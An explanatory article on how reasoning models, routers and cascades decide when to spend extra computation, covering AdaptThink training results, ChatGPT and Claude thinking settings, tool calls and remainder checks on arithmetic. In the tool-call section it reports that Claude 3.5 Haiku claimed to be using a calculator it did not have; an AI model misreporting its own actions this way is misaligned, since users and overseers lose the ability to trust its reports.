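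Always escalating is therefore a serious alternative, and it requires no detector. In this example, it becomes the better policy if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 284 units, or if the penalty for escalating falls below about 7.7. A detector is most useful when the penalty for escalating is high and errors are bad but not disastrous.

Each missed task adds 79 units to the total and each false alarm adds 21, so catching one more over-budget task lowers the total even if it brings up to three more false alarms. A more sensitive detector that caught 95% of these tasks but raised false alarms on 30% of the others would reduce the total to 12,895.

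The probe-based router that saved about 70% on competition maths used a similar calculation. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the success estimates limits such a router's performance more than the rule for choosing between models does.

### Models that choose whether to think

Developers can train a reasoning model to decide when to think at length, without a separate detector. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdaptThink* with two small DeepSeek-R1 models, which originally wrote a long chain of thought for every problem. The trained models can skip the chain of thought by starting a reply with the marker that normally ends the reasoning, then writing only a solution.

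These solutions still contain some working, averaging about 280 tokens on school word problems. The choice is therefore between short and long working, and the study doesn't test the kind of direct answer that fails on long products.

During training, each reply earned 1 point if it was right and a bonus of 0.05 if it skipped the long reasoning. Training also subtracted the original model's average score on that problem from both kinds of reply, which doesn't change which kind scores higher. Skipping therefore raises the average score only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 5 percentage points. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time with long reasoning and 87% without, skipping earns 0.92 on average and reasoning earns 0.90. The bonus plays the same role as (E − D)/L in the threshold formula, since both set how much extra reasoning must raise the chance of a right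 answer to be worth using.

The original models never skipped their reasoning, so training on their own replies would have given them no examples of skipping it. Zhang and colleagues solved this by forcing the models to skip reasoning in half of the training replies.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first two rows show the original model with and without long reasoning.

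| | GSM8K (school) | MATH500 (competition) | AIME 2024 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason: accuracy (%) | 87.9 | 90.2 | 53.5 |
| Never reason: accuracy (%) | 85.1 | 80.6 | 24.2 |
| AdaptThink: accuracy (%) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 55.6 |
| AdaptThink: skipped reasoning (%) | 99.6 | 76.6 | 6.3 |
| Always reason: average tokens | 682 | 3,674 | 10,306 |
| AdaptThink: average tokens | 309 | 1,875 | 8,599 |

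The model trained with AdaptThink skipped its reasoning on nearly all the easy problems and very few of the hardest ones. Its average accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the original model's, but the extra training may explain some of that gain. A competing method that always reasons, but learns to do so more briefly, raised average accuracy by 1.0 point.

With a bonus of 0.1, the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 83.5% of AIME problems and got 26.7% right. With no bonus, it skipped only 0.2% and got 34.8% right. Even with no bonus, it skipped at least half of the problems in the two easier sets, so reasoning at length seems to have had little advantage there.

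Both models had trained only on maths. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they skipped their reasoning on about 16% of questions, and one was slightly more accurate than before and the other clearly more accurate. This is some evidence that the ability to choose when to reason carries over to new kinds of question, or at least that the models skip reasoning sparingly on unfamiliar ones.

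Other training methods were less effective at teaching models when to skip reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on correct replies, using short ones for problems where skipping did at least as well. This model skipped its reasoning more often on AIME (21.0%) than on the school problems (8.8%), and its average accuracy fell by 5.1 points. *Ada-RS* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when training Qwen3-8B to make correct tool calls. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, the model still thought every time. After ordinary fine-tuning, it thought only about half the time, but at great length. Filtering the training replies with a reward for efficiency made it think much less often without losing accuracy.

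Several other methods also use reinforcement learning. *Learning When to Think* (2025) found that adding an ellipsis to the prompt makes R1-style models switch at random between thinking and not thinking. It then trained them in three stages so that the choice depends on the problem. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a method that adjusts the penalties during training to move the boundary between direct answers and written reasoning.

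### Routers and defaults in products

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the choice was based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on users' preferences between replies, their switches between models and the measured correctness of replies.

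Two of these signals are weak evidence about confident wrong answers. A user who doesn't notice that the middle digits of a product are wrong has no reason to switch models, and may prefer the wrong reply because it came sooner. Only measured correctness would reveal the mistake, and measuring it requires knowing the right answer.

The Decoder reports that some users found GPT-5's router opaque and that it did not always pick the most capable version of the model. Some users also suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models.

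OpenAI then enabled the fast GPT-5.1 model to select when to use extra reasoning, while a separate Auto setting continued to route questions between models. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation of this in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. They now got the fast GPT-5.2 model unless they chose to use reasoning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give maximising choice as the reason. A short news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), instead reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred speed. The Decoder also reports that reasoning models can take minutes to answer and that most users don't want to wait.

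After this change, users had to decide whether a problem needed more computation, but someone who asks for the product of two long numbers usually doesn't know that a fast model may fail on it.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu in March 2026. With GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, users set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a setting, available only to Business customers, that lets the fast mode think more when needed. The web version of the Plus and Pro plans doesn't have it.

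Even a user who asks for more reasoning may not know how much the model will do. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time at two settings because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally shortened the longer "Extended" setting, and did not restore it until February. Usage limits can also override the user's choice. When subscribers to the $200 plan run out of GPT-6 Pro messages for the week, ChatGPT switches them to an older model at medium effort, however hard the next question is.

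Anthropic leaves more of the decision to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude judges each request and decides whether to think and how much. Developers set an effort level that influences this decision:

| Effort level | How often Claude thinks |
|---|---|
| Max and extra high | Always |
| High (the default) | Almost always |
| Medium | May skip simple questions |
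| Low | Skips simple tasks |

The default is close to always escalating, so Claude has few chances to answer an over-budget question too soon. The risk is greater at lower levels, where Claude has to recognise which questions only look simple. Anthropic also suggests instructions for developers who want less thinking, including "When in doubt, respond directly." This saves time on easy requests, but on over-budget tasks it tells Claude to answer immediately when it should think first. Anthropic advises developers to measure the effect of such instructions on answer quality before using them.

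Developers can no longer set the exact amount of reasoning on some models. According to AWS, which offers Claude through its cloud service, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview reject a fixed thinking budget and accept only adaptive thinking.

Microsoft sells a router, a small model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict which of many other models will do best on each prompt. According to Microsoft, the router's default mode considers every model whose predicted quality is within a small range of the best, for example 1% to 2%, and picks the most cost-effective. This limits the loss of quality only if the predictions are accurate. If the router misclassifies a multiplication of long numbers as easy, it may rate a weak model almost as highly as a strong one and choose the weak model because it is cheaper.

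The models behind a router can also change. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft updated the default set of models without a new version number, so some customers' questions could go to two models they had never tested. Customers who had chosen their own set were unaffected. For everyone else, the update could make earlier tests of which problems the system gets wrong out of date.

### Deciding to call a tool

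A language model calls a tool by writing text in a special format. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model therefore chooses whether to call a calculator in the same way it chooses any other token. When it is about to answer 4,837 × 6,259, it may write 3, the first digit of the product, instead of starting a tool call.

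The evidence suggests that models aren't very good at choosing when to use more computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes didn't run code on long additions even though it could, and when Saxena and Upadhyay inserted words of doubt, the extra searches that models made were hardly better targeted than random ones. A model's claim that it used a tool isn't proof that it did, since Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to be using a calculator it didn't have.

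Training could improve the model's decision about whether to call the calculator, as AdaptThink did for the decision about whether to think. A developer could reward correct answers and subtract a small penalty for each call. But a large penalty would teach the model to guess whenever it was fairly likely to be right. If the training problems contained mostly short numbers, the model could also learn to call the calculator rarely and then fail to use it for long ones.

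Kreitner and colleagues point out that to use a tool, the model has to identify each operation, construct the call correctly and wait for the result, which adds delay and new sources of error. The model then has to copy the result into its reply, and Gemini sometimes copied it wrongly. Developers can avoid copying errors by having the software insert the number.

### Checking a cheap answer first

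A router has to predict failure before the model answers. A cascade first runs a model that needs less computation, checks its answer, and escalates only if the check fails. The check has more information than the router because it can examine the answer. Some earlier routers also use extra computation before deciding. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe one that calls models several times to estimate confidence.

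Long before computers, people used a quick check for multiplication. A number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. The digits of 4,837 and 6,259 each add up to 22, which leaves 4. Since 4 × 4 = 16 leaves 7, the product must leave 7. The digits of 30,274,783 add up to 34, which also leaves 7, so that answer passes the check.

The digits of the wrong answer 30,218,783 add up to 32, so it leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 9. The same check catches the wrong answer 26,911 for 299 × 89, which leaves 1 instead of 7, and GPT-4's wrong answer 9,677 for 13 × 745, which leaves 2 instead of 1. These are hand calculations, not experimental results, and three examples don't show how often the check would catch a model's errors.

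If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine possible remainders, the check would catch eight out of nine. On the invented set of 1,000 tasks, it would escalate about 267 of the 300 wrong answers and none of the right ones. The total computation would be about 10,200 units, or 11,200 if each check used as much computation as a direct answer. Both figures are lower than the detector's 13,510.

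The check reliably catches some kinds of addition error but does poorly on others. It always catches a single missed or extra carry, because the error changes the sum by a power of ten, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so the sum's own remainder must change.

A sum of misaligned numbers can pass the check, because shifting a number by whole digits adds zeros to the end, which doesn't change the sum of its digits. In the earlier example of 555,555 + 123,456, the correct sum, 679,011, leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 9. Shifting the first number by one digit gives 5,679,006, which is more than eight times too large but also leaves a remainder of 6.

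Dividing by 11 instead of 9 catches most shifts by one or three places. Bie and colleagues found that these shifts were typical for most of the models they tested, with one place more common for Gemini and Gemma and three more common for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. But dividing by 11 misses this shift because 555,555 is a multiple of 11. A rough estimate of the size catches it, so the two checks work well together.

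Real misaligned answers would also fail the check more often than this example suggests. Bie and colleagues note that models tend to make further mistakes as they continue such an answer, and these would usually change the remainder.

A remainder check has little practical use when a calculator is available, because software that can extract two numbers and find their remainders can also multiply them. Cascades are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a simulator can test a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, a program can run tests on code, and a single multiplication can test a claimed pair of factors.

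Without such a check, a cascade often has to rely on a model's judgement, which can be poor. When GPT-OSS-20B checked its own answers, it rejected 46% of the wrong ones and 57% of the right ones. A checker with those rates would escalate 537 of the 1,000 invented tasks and still let through 162 wrong direct answers. The total cost would be about 29,000, much more than the cost of escalating everything.

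### Whether tools make the problem obsolete

A calculator largely solves this problem for plain arithmetic, because the model no longer has to do the multiplication itself. A simple rule in the software could send every expression such as "4,837 × 6,259" to a calculator before the model starts to answer. The rule would also send easy products, but a calculator call takes so little computation that the unnecessary calls would hardly matter. Even Bie and colleagues, who document how badly models add, accept that tools or special training could probably fix the specific problems they describe.

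They argue, however, that fixing weaknesses one at a time as people discover them is not a practical way to build reliable general-purpose systems. A rule that checks for multiplication signs misses a word problem that requires a long product, a request to count the entries in a pasted list, or a two-hop question about an element and an inventor's age. The system still needs a way to detect that these tasks require more computation and to choose the right kind.

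Giving every problem more computation removes the need to recognise hard ones at the start, and it may be the best policy for a developer who can accept the delay. The model still has to recognise hard steps as it reasons. The small transformer that got 983 × 43 wrong was already writing out its work, but it needed to recognise that adding all the partial products in one line was too hard, and either split that line into smaller steps or use a calculator.
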